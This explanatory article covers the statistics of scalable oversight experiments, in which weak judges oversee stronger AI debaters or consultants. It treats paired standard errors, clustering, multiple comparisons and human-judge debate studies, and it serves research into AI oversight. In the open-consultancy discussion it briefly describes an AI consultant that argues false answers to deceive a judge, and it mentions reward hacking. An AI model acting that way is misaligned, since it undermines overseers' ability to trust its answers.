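# Statistical reliability and replication in scalable oversight experiments

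## What oversight experiments compare and what can vary

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors at the task. For example, a person may have to decide whether to accept a long proof they cannot follow. If a developer trains an AI system on that person's approval, every mistaken approval rewards a mistake. Researchers have proposed several protocols, which are fixed procedures for helping a judge (a person or weaker model) reach a verdict. The best known is debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of the judge. Experiments usually rank protocols by how often judges reach the right verdict under each. Whether a repeat experiment would produce the same ranking depends on what the experimenters compared and how much they let vary.

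### Why the judges are weak

In an experiment on AI systems that outperformed every human expert, nobody could check whether the judge's verdicts were right. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) developed a way around this problem, based on a proposal called sandwiching that the researcher Ajeya Cotra had made a year earlier. Researchers pick a task at which a model does better than typical people but worse than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable answers from the model without help from the experts, who only check the results at the end. The non-experts are in the position everyone might be in with later systems, with a capable helper they cannot trust and no sure way to check its answers.

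Most experiments simplify this in two ways. Bowman and colleagues dropped the experts and used test sets that already had answer keys. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, did the same and also replaced the human non-experts with weaker language models, which are cheaper and quicker to run. A weak model's errors need not resemble a person's, but a weak model may be the supervisor that developers use in practice. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, expect that developers could well use a previous-generation model to judge the next generation during training. Their experiment used the answer key only for scoring, not for debate training, because a developer who had the key would not need the judge.

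All of this assumes that a protocol that helps on questions with answer keys also helps on questions without them, and no statistical analysis can test that assumption.

### One experiment, step by step

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test about long texts. The texts used were science-fiction stories with a median length of about 7,000 tokens (word fragments). For each question, the experimenters kept only the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. They showed the story to the debaters but not to the judge, which makes this a hidden-text setting.

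Two copies of a strong model each receive the story, the question and one of the two answers to defend. They argue for three rounds, both writing at once, with at most 150 words per speech. Both may quote from the story, and a program marks the quotations that match the text so that the judge knows which ones to trust. The judge reads the transcript and picks an answer. The judge's accuracy is the share of questions on which this pick matches the answer key. Language-model judges tend to favour one position in the transcript, so the experimenters have them judge every debate twice, with the order of the debaters swapped.

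They then ran the same questions through a different protocol and subtracted one score from the other to get the lift. This is an inference-only experiment, meaning they prompted existing models without training any to debate.

### The protocols

Debate comes in two main forms. In the one just described, the experimenters assign the debaters opposing answers. In the other, which Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a proposer writes its own solution and argues for it, and a critic may agree or disagree.

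In consultancy, a single AI system argues for a single answer. In assigned consultancy, the experimenters choose that answer, usually picking a wrong one half the time, and the judge can often ask questions. In open consultancy, the AI system chooses the answer. In direct question answering, the baseline, the judge has no helper. In hidden-text settings, Kenton and colleagues ran this baseline both without the article, as a floor, and with it, as an approximate ceiling.

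Experiments can use the same name for different procedures. For open consultancy, Kenton and colleagues (2024) reused their assigned consultancy runs, keeping only those in which the consultant was defending the answer it would have given on its own. Elasky and colleagues had the proposer write a solution and then defend it. Direct question answering also differs in Elasky and colleagues' experiment, because the judge model must solve the whole problem, whereas in every other protocol it only accepts or rejects a finished solution. Their fairer no-argument baseline, called openings-only consultancy, shows the judge the proposed solution without any speeches.

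### A consultant who must be wrong half the time

Suppose a consultant, left to choose, would pick the right answer to 90 questions out of 100, and suppose the judge believes whatever a consultant argues. With assigned answers the judge scores 50%. With open answers the same judge scores 90%. Now take a more discerning judge, who accepts a correct consultant's answer 80% of the time and a wrong one's 60% of the time. With assigned answers this judge is right in 80% of one half of the cases and 40% of the other, which averages 60%. With open answers the score is 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 40, or 76%. A debate protocol that brings this judge to 70% therefore beats assigned consultancy by ten points and loses to open consultancy by six. (The sum is a little kind to open consultancy. The questions a consultant gets wrong by itself are probably harder than average, and judges catch those errors less often.)

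Fabien Roger's post *Open consultancy* (2024) made this point to researchers who were using the assigned version as their standard comparison. Roger's argument also applies to a consultant that wants to deceive. Suppose *c* is how convincing the best case for the true answer is, and *d* is how convincing the best case for the false answer is. If training rewards the consultant only for convincing the judge, and the consultant knows both values, it will argue for the truth whenever *c* is greater than *d*. Assigned consultancy can beat chance only under that same condition, so random assignment gives little protection. It helps only when the false case is at least as convincing as the true one, and choosing the answer by coin toss would then work as well.

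Roger went further and described a case in which open consultancy beats debate. In this case, the convincingness of arguments varies with standard deviation *s* around a mean of +*e* for true answers and −*e* for false ones. If *e* is a tenth of *s*, the true side wins a debate only about 56% of the time. A consultant that cannot foresee the noise still does best by always arguing for the true answer, so open consultancy is always right. Roger acknowledges that the example assumes hearing two arguments side by side doesn't change how convincing either one is.

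Akbir Khan, first author of the hidden-story experiment, objected to this in the comments. He argued that debate gets most of its power from direct comparison. A model can write a plausible case that √3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a non-expert might accept either one alone. When a false argument presented alone is as persuasive as a true one, a deceptive open consultant can exploit every question. Roger replied that how often this happens is an empirical matter.

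Another commenter, who had helped run the earlier experiments, gave a different defense of the 50/50 design. If a model is already right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by deferring to it, without supervising it. Starting every protocol from even odds makes it easier to see how much information the judge gains. The commenter added that open consultancy should be compared with an open form of debate. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, illustrate the problem of deference with a hypothetical protocol called OpenTrust, in which the judge always believes the AI system. Because today's models are mostly truthful, OpenTrust would outscore any protocol that relies on a weak judge's discernment, even though it involves no oversight.

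The two baselines suit different claims. If debate beats assigned consultancy, judges tell truth from falsehood better after hearing both sides than after hearing one side picked at random. That is a weak test, as Kenton and colleagues (2024) acknowledged of their own result. To show that debate improves on what a developer would otherwise do, an experiment needs to compare it with open consultancy or direct question answering, and to count separately how often the judge catches wrong answers.

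### Accuracy and macro-F1

That separate count matters because accuracy can hide it. With two answers in random order, a judge who always gives the same verdict scores 50%, and accuracy is a fair measure. When the judge must accept or reject a single proposed solution, correct solutions may far outnumber wrong ones. Take 100 solutions, 80 of them correct, and two invented judges:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
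|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted (of 80) | 80 | 64 |
| Wrong solutions rejected (of 20) | 2 | 16 |
| Accuracy | 82% | 80% |
| F1 for correct solutions | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| F1 for wrong solutions | 0.18 | 0.62 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.54 | 0.74 |

Judge A endorses nearly everything and has the best accuracy. F1 measures how well a judge recognises one class, and equals 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses). For wrong solutions, Judge A has 2 hits, no false alarms and 18 misses, so its F1 is 4/22. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the two classes' F1 scores, so failing at the rare class lowers it as much as failing at the common one.

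Elasky and colleagues chose macro-F1 because consultancy pushes judges towards agreeing with the proposer, and accuracy would reward a judge for defaulting to one verdict. Kenton and colleagues (2026) used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which also draws on all four kinds of outcome. Judge A scores 0.29 on it and Judge B scores 0.51. Scores on these scales can't be reliably converted from one to another. Judge B scores 20 points higher than Judge A on macro-F1 but gives two fewer correct verdicts per hundred.

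### Layers of variation

A lift is an average over many choices, some that the experimenters made deliberately and some that were settled by chance. Every layer in the table below could have been different.

| Layer | What a fresh draw changes | Claim that needs several draws |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | The items the judge sees | The lift holds for similar questions |
| Passages | The text behind a group of questions | The lift holds for other texts |
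| Generated speeches | The arguments, sampled anew from the same models | The lift does not hang on one set of transcripts |
| Prompts | The instructions to debaters and judge | The lift survives rewording |
| Judges | The person or model that gives verdicts | Other judges would gain too |
| Model pairings | The combination of arguing and judging model | The protocol helps weaker models oversee stronger ones generally |
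| Datasets | The kind of task | The lift carries over, say, from reading to mathematics |
| Training runs | The seed, and so the trained model | The training method causes the gain, not a lucky run |

A claim limited to the questions tested needs less evidence than a broader one. NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes in its *New Report* (February 2026) between benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a particular set of questions, and generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a driving test whose questions are public. If only those questions matter, the chance involved in selecting them can be ignored. This is rarely true of oversight experiments, because a debate protocol, for example, has to be useful beyond 400 particular questions about science-fiction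 stories.

More data at one layer does not make up for thin data at another. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, sets this out for scores that models give, and the same reasoning applies to a lift. Leaving aside interactions between layers, the variance of the average lift is roughly

σ²(questions)/N + σ²(prompts)/V + σ²(pairings)/M

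for N questions, V prompts and M pairings, where each σ² measures how much the lift itself changes across that layer. Say the lift varies with a standard deviation of 50 points from question to question and 5 points from prompt to prompt, and the experimenters use one prompt and one pairing. With 100 questions, questions and prompt each contribute an error of 5 points, or about 7 together. With 10,000 questions the total is still 5, all of it from the prompt. Worse, an error bar computed from the questions alone would show half a point.

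The layer that matters most depends on the task. When Messing had several models rate the safety of chatbot answers, the choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance in the average rating, but on a multiple-choice test with an answer key, the questions accounted for most of it. *CyclicJudge* (2026) puts the judge's share above 94% on MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks that models grade. These figures describe scores, whereas a lift is a difference between scores, so a judge's leniency largely cancels if it is the same under both protocols. Differences in how much judges gain from debate do not cancel, and measuring them requires running several judges through both protocols. Layers can also interact. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), a test of models that grade other models' use of software tools, the effect of the judge's prompt format varied with the pairing of judge and generator, and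 on hard queries even the direction of the effect varied.

Messing treats the choice of model as fixed because people select judges deliberately and seldom mean to generalise to a population of models. Claims about oversight, however, are usually meant to generalise in this way. Elasky and colleagues used 976 programming problems, but their explanation of when debate helps rests on five pairings, which were not drawn at random. They acknowledge the small number of pairings.

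Researchers can easily mistake repeating one layer of an experiment for repeating another. Kenton and colleagues (2026) had their judge vote eight times on each transcript during training, which averages out the judge's own randomness but not the variation between training runs. To deal with position bias, Khan and colleagues showed the judge the same speeches in the opposite order, whereas Kenton and colleagues (2024) generated new debates for the reversed order, which varies the speeches as well.

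### Reanalysis and replication

The terms for repeating a study vary by field. FORRT's *Understanding Reproductions and Replications*, a handbook chapter from a network for open research, uses "reproduction" for work on the same data and "replication" for work on new data, but warns that some fields reverse the two meanings. "Reanalysis" is a less ambiguous term for work on the same data.

A reanalysis recomputes the result from the saved verdicts, either with the original code or with different choices, such as macro-F1 instead of accuracy, or passages instead of questions as the unit of analysis. It costs almost nothing and can overturn a finding. FORRT describes a study in which 29 teams used the same data on football referees to test whether darker-skinned players get more red cards. Twenty teams found a significant effect and nine did not.

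A direct replication runs the experiment again as closely as possible and collects new data. Elsherif and Evans note in their glossary entry *Direct replication* that the term has no agreed technical meaning and no sharp border with conceptual replication, and they advise listing the relevant differences instead of arguing over exactness. For an oversight experiment, the list can follow the layers above, covering whether the questions, prompts and judge are the same and whether the speeches are new or stored. Elasky and colleagues reran only the judging step on stored transcripts, with a stronger judge and with a simpler prompt. The rerun gives evidence about the judge and the prompt, but not about whether the debaters would argue as well again.

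A conceptual replication tests the same claim with a different design. For example, Kenton and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison of debate with consultancy from stories the judge could not see to mathematics and logic. Agreement between the results is more valuable than it would be in a close copy, because it extends the claim to new conditions. Disagreement is harder to interpret, because the original result may have been due to chance or may hold only when the judge cannot see the text, and a conceptual replication alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

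## How much data a ranking of two protocols needs

If a repeat experiment reverses a ranking, the original experiment may have been too small to rank the protocols at all. An invented example shows how to check. A judge answers the same 400 questions under protocol A and under protocol B:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| A wrong | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 280 | 120 | 400 |

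Protocol A scores 75% and protocol B scores 70%, a difference of 5 points. Another set of 400 questions would have given a somewhat different gap, and the experimenters need to know how much it would vary.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) collects standard methods for working out how much data a ranking needs, and much current practice in evaluating language models follows them. Miller treats the questions as a random sample from a larger population that nobody sees in full. But only 16% of 445 benchmark papers used any statistical test, according to the newsletter post *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*.

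### The paired standard error

Each question gets a difference of +1 if only A got it right, −1 if only B did, and 0 if both were right or both were wrong. The average difference is (60 − 40)/400 = 0.05, which is the lift. The average squared difference is 100/400 = 0.25, so the variance is 0.25 − 0.05² = 0.2475 and the standard deviation is about 0.50. The standard error, which measures how much an average varies from one sample to another, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of questions, or 0.50/20 = 0.025 (2.5 points). A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the lift, from 0.1 to 9.9 points.

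An analyst who had only the two percentages would have to treat them as scores on separate sets of questions. The variances of the two scores then add up, and the standard error is

√[(0.75 × 0.25 + 0.70 × 0.30)/400] ≈ 3.15 points.

The interval now runs from −1.2 to 11.2 and includes zero. The paired standard error is smaller because the protocols tend to succeed on the same questions. In general, Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B), and here the covariance is 0.60 − 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.075. An unpaired design would need about 640 questions per protocol, instead of 400, to match the precision of the paired design.

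Papers often report accuracies without the table of agreements that the paired formula needs. Wang compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that the paired standard error is usually close to the standard error of one model's own score. In the example, that rule gives 2.2 points, which is close to 2.5. Because the rule comes from comparing models, it is only a rough guide for comparing protocols.

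Readers should also check whether an error bar shows one standard error or a 95% interval. According to the newsletter post, AI developers nearly always plot one standard error, which here would be ±2.5 rather than ±4.9.

### McNemar's test

The standard test for paired right-or-wrong data, McNemar's test, uses only the 100 questions on which the protocols disagree. If neither protocol were better, each disagreement would be a coin toss and A would win about 50. The test statistic is

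(60 − 40)²/(60 + 40) = 4.0,

which gives a p-value of 0.046. That is the probability of a split at least this uneven if the protocols were equally good. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

This version of the test replaces the coin-toss probabilities with a smooth approximation. Adding up the exact probabilities gives a p-value of 0.057, which is not significant. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found the same disagreement on a public leaderboard, where two models differed by 0.46 points over 10,042 questions and the two versions gave p-values of 0.049 and 0.054. It isn't sensible in either case to let the ranking depend on which version the analyst chose.

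The p-value also doesn't measure the size of the lift. If the judge had answered 3,000 more easy questions correctly under both protocols, the p-value would be the same but the lift would fall to 0.6 points.

### What the experiment could have detected

With a standard error of 2.5 points, the measured lift must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, or 4.9 points, to reach significance. If the true lift were exactly 4.9 points, the measured lift would fall short half the time. For the experiment to reach significance 80% of the time, the true lift must be another 0.84 standard errors higher. The minimum detectable effect is therefore (1.96 + 0.84) × 2.5, or about 7 points.

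The measured lift of 5 points is smaller than that. If the true lift is also 5 points, an exact repeat with 400 new questions would reach significance only about 52% of the time. A nonsignificant repeat would therefore be poor evidence against the original finding.

Small experiments also exaggerate the effects they detect, as Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019) warn in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*. If the true lift were 2 points, the example experiment would detect it about one time in eight, and the measured lift would then be at least 4.9 points, more than twice the true value.

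Turning the formula round gives the number of questions needed for a lift of size δ:

n = 2.8² × variance/δ².

With the variance from the example, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 780 questions, a 3-point difference about 2,200 and a 2-point difference about 4,900. In Miller's worked example, detecting a 3-point difference takes only 969 questions, and Miller therefore suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000. But Miller's example assumes continuous scores, no randomness in the answers and a variance of 1/9. Right-or-wrong verdicts that differ on a quarter of the questions have more than twice that variance.

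Standard software can make the required number look smaller than it is. Kotawala took two models with accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3 between their scores. The right answer is 1,028 questions. Several common calculators return the number per group for an unpaired design, and an analyst who then multiplies by one minus the correlation, as seems natural, gets 515. (Kotawala also describes Miller's formula as unpaired, which is a mistake, since it includes the covariance.)

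Precision can be improved by adding questions or by averaging several runs on each question. Averaging reduces the part of the variance that comes from the model giving different answers to the same question on different runs. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Wang found that with paired data, this variation between runs typically accounts for most of the variance.

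Setting a model's temperature (the degree of randomness in its output) to zero does not have the same benefit. In an example from Miller, it triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4, because a question the model would get right 60% of the time becomes one it always gets right. The total variance is then as large as with a single random answer, and averaging repeated answers cannot reduce it.

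### Several questions about one passage

The calculation so far assumes 400 unrelated questions. Suppose instead that the judge answers 10 questions on each of 40 passages. If debate works well on one passage, perhaps because its key facts are easy to quote, it will tend to help with all 10 questions about that passage.

Let σ² be the variance of the paired differences, and let ρ be the intraclass correlation, meaning the correlation between two differences from the same passage. The sum of *m* differences from one passage has variance

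*m*σ² + *m*(*m* − 1)ρσ²,

which is 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times the variance for unrelated questions. Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect. With ten questions per passage and ρ = 0.1, it is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. The standard error grows by √1.9, from 2.5 to 3.4 points, and the interval becomes −1.7 to 11.7. The 400 questions are worth about 210 unrelated ones, and the minimum detectable effect rises to 9.6 points.

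Even with unlimited questions on these 40 passages, the standard error could not fall below 2.5 points. The experimenters could have reached the same standard error by asking one question on each of 400 passages.

Miller found that the clustered standard error for real single-model scores was 3.05 times the naive one on DROP, a reading-comprehension test, and 1.10 times on RACE-H, another such test. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, found that the correlation between problems from the same source also varied widely. It was about 0.74 among variants of one mathematics template and about 0.04 among programming tasks from one software repository. The standard deviation of a model's score on 100 mathematics problems was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten.

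A passage's difficulty, like a judge's leniency, largely cancels out of a lift, so the relevant correlation is between the differences, and it can still be high. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) reports an experiment on AI code editing with 13 repeats of each task, in which the design effect for paired differences ranged from 2.4 to 12.4. At 12.4, the 13 repeats provide barely more information than one.

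Even a tiny correlation matters when clusters are large. Kotawala grouped the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, into its 14 subjects. The typical correlation between paired differences was 0.001, but with about 859 questions per subject, the typical design effect was 1.88. For one pair of models 6.6 points apart, the number of questions needed rose from 432 to 13,621, which is more than the test contains.

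These corrections work poorly with few clusters, because the data then contain little information about how clusters vary. Qiu tried the usual remedy of resampling whole clusters. Intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so 85% with ten templates and 53% with two repositories. Qiu got better results by taking the correlation from earlier evaluations.

### Five pairings are a sample of five

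Now suppose the experimenters run the comparison on five model pairings, again with an average lift of 5 points, and that the true lift varies between pairings with a standard deviation of 7 points. They want to claim that A beats B whenever weaker models judge stronger ones.

For this claim, each pairing is one observation, so the standard error of the average lift is 7/√5, or 3.1 points. Because the experimenters have to estimate the 7 from only five values, they use Student's t distribution, which replaces the multiplier 1.96 with 2.78 and makes the interval ±8.7 points. Adding the error from having 400 questions per pairing widens it to about ±9, so the average lift could lie anywhere from −4 to 14 points.

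An analyst who treated all 2,000 pairs of verdicts as independent would report ±2.2 instead. At best, that interval supports a claim about these five pairings. Even with unlimited questions, the interval for the broader claim would be ±8.7. Narrowing it to ±5 takes eleven pairings.

How much the lift varies between pairings also matters to anyone using the protocol. If the true lifts follow a normal distribution with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 7, protocol A makes verdicts worse in about one pairing in four.

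All this assumes that the pairings are independent random draws, but they rarely are. If several share a judge, for example, five pairings provide less information than five independent ones would. Miller's article covers the choice of questions and the randomness of answers, but not variation between prompts or pairings, so an analyst can follow it exactly and still report an interval far too narrow for a general claim.

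### The paired bootstrap and its trouble with three seeds

The standard-error formula works for averages. Macro-F1 is not an average over questions, so analysts often use a paired bootstrap instead. They draw 400 questions at random from the original 400, with replacement, so some questions appear more than once and others not at all. They keep both protocols' verdicts on each question drawn, recompute the two scores and take the difference. They repeat this several thousand times and use the middle 95% of the differences as the 95% confidence interval. If several questions share a passage, they draw whole passages instead of single questions.

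For accuracy on 400 unrelated questions, the result is close to the formula's. With less data, both methods give intervals that are too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated thousands of small tests and found that with 100 questions, the standard 95% interval for a single score contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They found similar problems with paired comparisons, clustered questions and F1 scores, and recommended Bayesian intervals for small samples.

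The problem gets much worse when resampling training runs, because researchers can often run only a few. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (Du, 2025) tested a procedure for this situation on small image and text classifiers. For each of three seeds, Du trained a baseline and a modified version and recorded the difference in accuracy. Du's rule accepted an improvement only if a bootstrap interval for the average difference lay above zero and a sign-flip test gave a p-value below 0.05. The sign-flip test assumes that if the modification did nothing, each difference could as easily have had the opposite sign. It measures how often random signs would produce an average at least as far from zero as the observed one.

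None of the improvements passed. On one news-classification task, the modified version gained 1.03 points on average, with a bootstrap interval of 0.76 to 1.20. An ordinary unpaired test gave a p-value of 0.003, but the sign-flip test gave 0.24. No result could have passed with three seeds, though Du presents the failures as healthy caution. Three differences have 2³ = 8 possible sign patterns, and two of them (all plus and all minus) are equally extreme, so the p-value cannot go below 0.25, apart from small errors in estimating it. Passing requires at least six seeds. Du writes that the procedure gains reasonable power with five or more, but the minimum p-value with five is 2/32, or 0.0625, which is still too high to pass.

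The bootstrap check has the opposite fault. If all three differences have the same sign, every average of values drawn from them has that sign too, so the interval must exclude zero. This happens one time in four even when the modification has no effect.

Du also ran the procedure on cases with no improvement and reports no false positives. But in those cases the baseline and the modified version were identical and shared a seed, so the difference had to be zero. Every run also used the same test set, so the intervals do not include uncertainty from the choice of questions.

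With so few runs, a t interval on the paired differences is a workable alternative if the differences are roughly bell-shaped. Its multiplier is 4.30 for three seeds and 2.78 for five. Pairing by seed still helps if seeds that produce better results for one version tend to do so for the other.

### Many comparisons

An oversight experiment with four datasets and four judges allows 16 comparisons of protocols A and B. If the protocols are equally good and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive at p < 0.05 is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%. If the tests share questions or models, false positives tend to cluster and that chance falls, but the expected number of false positives is still 16 × 0.05 = 0.8.

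The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. The Holm correction gives the same protection and loses fewer real effects. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/*m*, where *m* is the number of tests, the second with 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on, stopping at the first failure. Take five invented comparisons, one of which has the p-value of 0.046 from the example above:

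| p-value | Holm threshold | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.05/5 = 0.0100 | Yes |
| 0.011 | 0.05/4 = 0.0125 | Yes |
| 0.020 | 0.05/3 = 0.0167 | No, stop here |
| 0.046 | 0.05/2 = 0.0250 | No |
| 0.300 | 0.05/1 = 0.0500 | No |

Without correction four comparisons would count as significant, with Holm two, and with Bonferroni only one.

Holm's relaxed thresholds still keep the chance of any false rejection at or below 5%. Suppose *k* of the *m* comparisons have no true effect. Before its first false rejection, the procedure can have rejected only the *m* − *k* comparisons with true effects, so the threshold at that step is at most 0.05/*k*. The chance that any of the *k* p-values is that small is at most *k* × 0.05/*k* = 5%. This holds even if the tests are not independent, which matters when every protocol faces the same questions.

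Correcting for multiple comparisons increases the amount of data needed. With 16 tests, the strictest threshold is about 0.003, and the minimum detectable effect at that threshold rises from 7 points to 9.4. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for these analyses, reports that a third of the gaps between neighbours in one public ranking of models were not significant after correction. Miller's article does not cover multiple comparisons, so following its advice does not protect against the false positives they can produce.

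Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2012), in *Why We (Usually) Don't Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons*, reject the focus on avoiding any single false positive and prefer to estimate all the effects together in a multilevel model. Such a model pulls each estimate towards the group average, with the strongest pull on the noisiest estimates. If the 16 true lifts had a standard deviation of 2.5 points and each measured lift had a standard error of 2.5, the model would move every lift halfway to the average. This would shrink an isolated high result without changing the threshold. The approach suits oversight experiments well when the comparisons measure the same lift under different conditions. With only a few conditions, though, there is very little data for estimating the spread between them. Neither the model nor an adjusted threshold can correct for comparisons that the researchers ran and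 left out.

### Significant in one setting but not in another

Suppose the experimenters compare A and B on 400 reading questions and 400 mathematics questions, with a standard error of 2.5 points for each subject. The lift is 7.0 points on reading (p = 0.005) and 3.2 on mathematics (p = 0.2). These results don't establish that A helps only with reading, or even that it helps more with reading than with mathematics, because the difference between the two lifts is 3.8 points with a standard error of about 3.5.

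The data do not support either conclusion. The two lifts differ by 3.8 points. Since they come from separate questions, the standard error of the difference is √(2.5² + 2.5²), or 3.5 points, which gives a p-value of about 0.28. The statistician Andrew Gelman used the same pair of p-values in the blog post *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) to show that the problem arises even when the p-values are not close to the significance threshold. He and Hal Stern had made the point earlier in *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant* (2006).

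The error is common. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* cites a survey of 520 neuroscience articles. About half of the articles with a factorial design, which crosses two factors such as drug and sex, contained the error. The paper's own analysis found the error just as common in neuroscience a decade later. Of the studies it examined that could have tested whether a treatment affected the sexes differently, only 29% did.

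If debate significantly beats direct question answering and consultancy does not, it does not follow that debate beats consultancy. To rank the two protocols, experimenters need to compare them directly, question by question. To compare lifts between two settings, they need an interval for the difference between the lifts. With 400 separate questions in each setting, the minimum detectable difference between lifts is about 10 points, so most experiments that are barely large enough to establish a lift are too small to show which setting has the larger one.

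### A null result needs an interval

After allowing for clustering, the lift in the original example is 5 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 11.7 and a p-value of about 0.15. A paper could truthfully report no significant difference between the protocols. But a reader who sees only the p-value may conclude that the protocols are equally good, even though the data are compatible with A adding 11 points.

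Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, explains that an ordinary p-value can be evidence against the hypothesis of no effect but never for it. To claim that two protocols are practically equal, researchers must first say how small a lift would be negligible. *Using Bayes to get the most out of non-significant results* gives the rule that the whole interval must then lie inside the negligible range. If anything within 2 points of zero counts as negligible, 400 questions cannot meet this rule, because the interval is ±4.9 points even if the measured lift is exactly zero. Meeting it would take at least 2,400 unrelated questions, under the same assumptions as before.

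The minimum detectable effect is useful for planning such an experiment, but it cannot replace the interval afterwards. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* points out that comparing an effect already tested with its minimum detectable effect only restates the p-value.

In *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026) give an example of a carefully reported null result from outside oversight research. They trained a coding model in two ways, with three seeds for each, and tested the resulting models on about 500 programming tasks. The average difference between the methods was 0.16 percentage points, with an interval from −0.41 to 0.72. They reported the smallest difference their main comparisons could detect and stated that their results did not show the methods to be equivalent. For each method, the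 gap between the best and worst seeds was larger than the average difference between the methods. In a related test, changing the software through which the model worked on the code changed its success rate by up to 7.1 points, while training improved it by less than one. A study with one seed and one piece of software could not have measured how much results varied across seeds or software.

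## Experiments with human judges

The results of experiments with human judges seem to conflict. Two from 2022 found no benefit from debate, while two from 2023 and 2024 found that debate beat consultancy by about ten points. Most of the papers give no interval for the difference between protocols. Unless a source is named, the intervals and minimum detectable effects below are calculated from the published figures, assuming that verdicts are independent.

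### Two null results

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired freelance writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about long stories. Each argument came with one to three short quotations. The judges were 194 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They could open the story for only 90 seconds. Some saw just the story, some also saw both sides' quotations, and some saw the story, the quotations and the arguments. Three workers judged each question in each condition, and nobody judged the same question twice.

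The paper splits the results by how the experimenters had chosen the wrong answer:

| Wrong answer chosen because it tempted | Story only | With quotations | With quotations and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hurried and careful readers | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Careful readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

Adding the arguments lowered accuracy in every row, by 1.6 to 4.6 points. The paper reports no confidence interval. The released data cover 1,472 questions, which would mean about 4,400 verdicts per condition and an interval of about ±2 points. The true interval is wider because questions share stories and workers judged many questions. Even an interval of ±6 points would rule out a gain of ten points.

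This null result concerns the effect of adding arguments to quotations. Quotations and arguments together raised accuracy by 1 to 5 points compared with the story alone.

The two sides had written their arguments independently, so neither answered the other. To test whether that was the problem, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added a round of counter-arguments. They also raised the time limit to five minutes per judgment and kept only the 16 best of 32 judges from a pilot. Judges could abstain, and the first pay scheme rewarded them for doing so when they were less than 60% sure. The second raised that threshold to 75%.

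Excluding abstentions, judges under the first scheme were right 78% of the time after reading arguments and counter-arguments, and 81% of the time with quotations alone. Under the second scheme, they were right 83% of the time in both conditions. Parrish and colleagues found no significant effect of the arguments using a repeated-measures analysis of variance, which treats the judge as the unit of analysis. This is appropriate when a few people give many verdicts, but it leaves little data. The degrees of freedom in one of their tests imply that it included 13 judges. If the effect of the arguments varied between judges with a standard deviation of 8 points, 13 judges would give an interval of about ±5 points, so a small benefit from debate is still possible.

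### Two positive results

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the story from the judge completely in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. The 19 participants, who served as both debaters and judges, were 12 members of New York University's debate team, six of the researchers and a master's student. The judge could question the debaters and decided when to end the debate. The study compared debate with a baseline of assigned consultancy.

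In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges were right in 130 of 154 debates (84%) and 71 of 96 consultancies (74%). These counts are derived from the percentages in the paper's table of errors. The paper reports a p-value of 0.04 from a test that treats each session as independent. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy runs from about 0 to 21 percentage points, and a continuity correction, a common adjustment for small samples, raises the p-value to 0.06.

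Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their sessions were not independent. Some stories supplied several questions, some questions had several debates, and the mix of participants differed between protocols. The researchers add robustness checks with partial controls. They also began collecting debates in February 2023 but introduced consultancy only in June. By then the judges had more practice, which would favour consultancy, but the debaters had also changed, which could favour either protocol.

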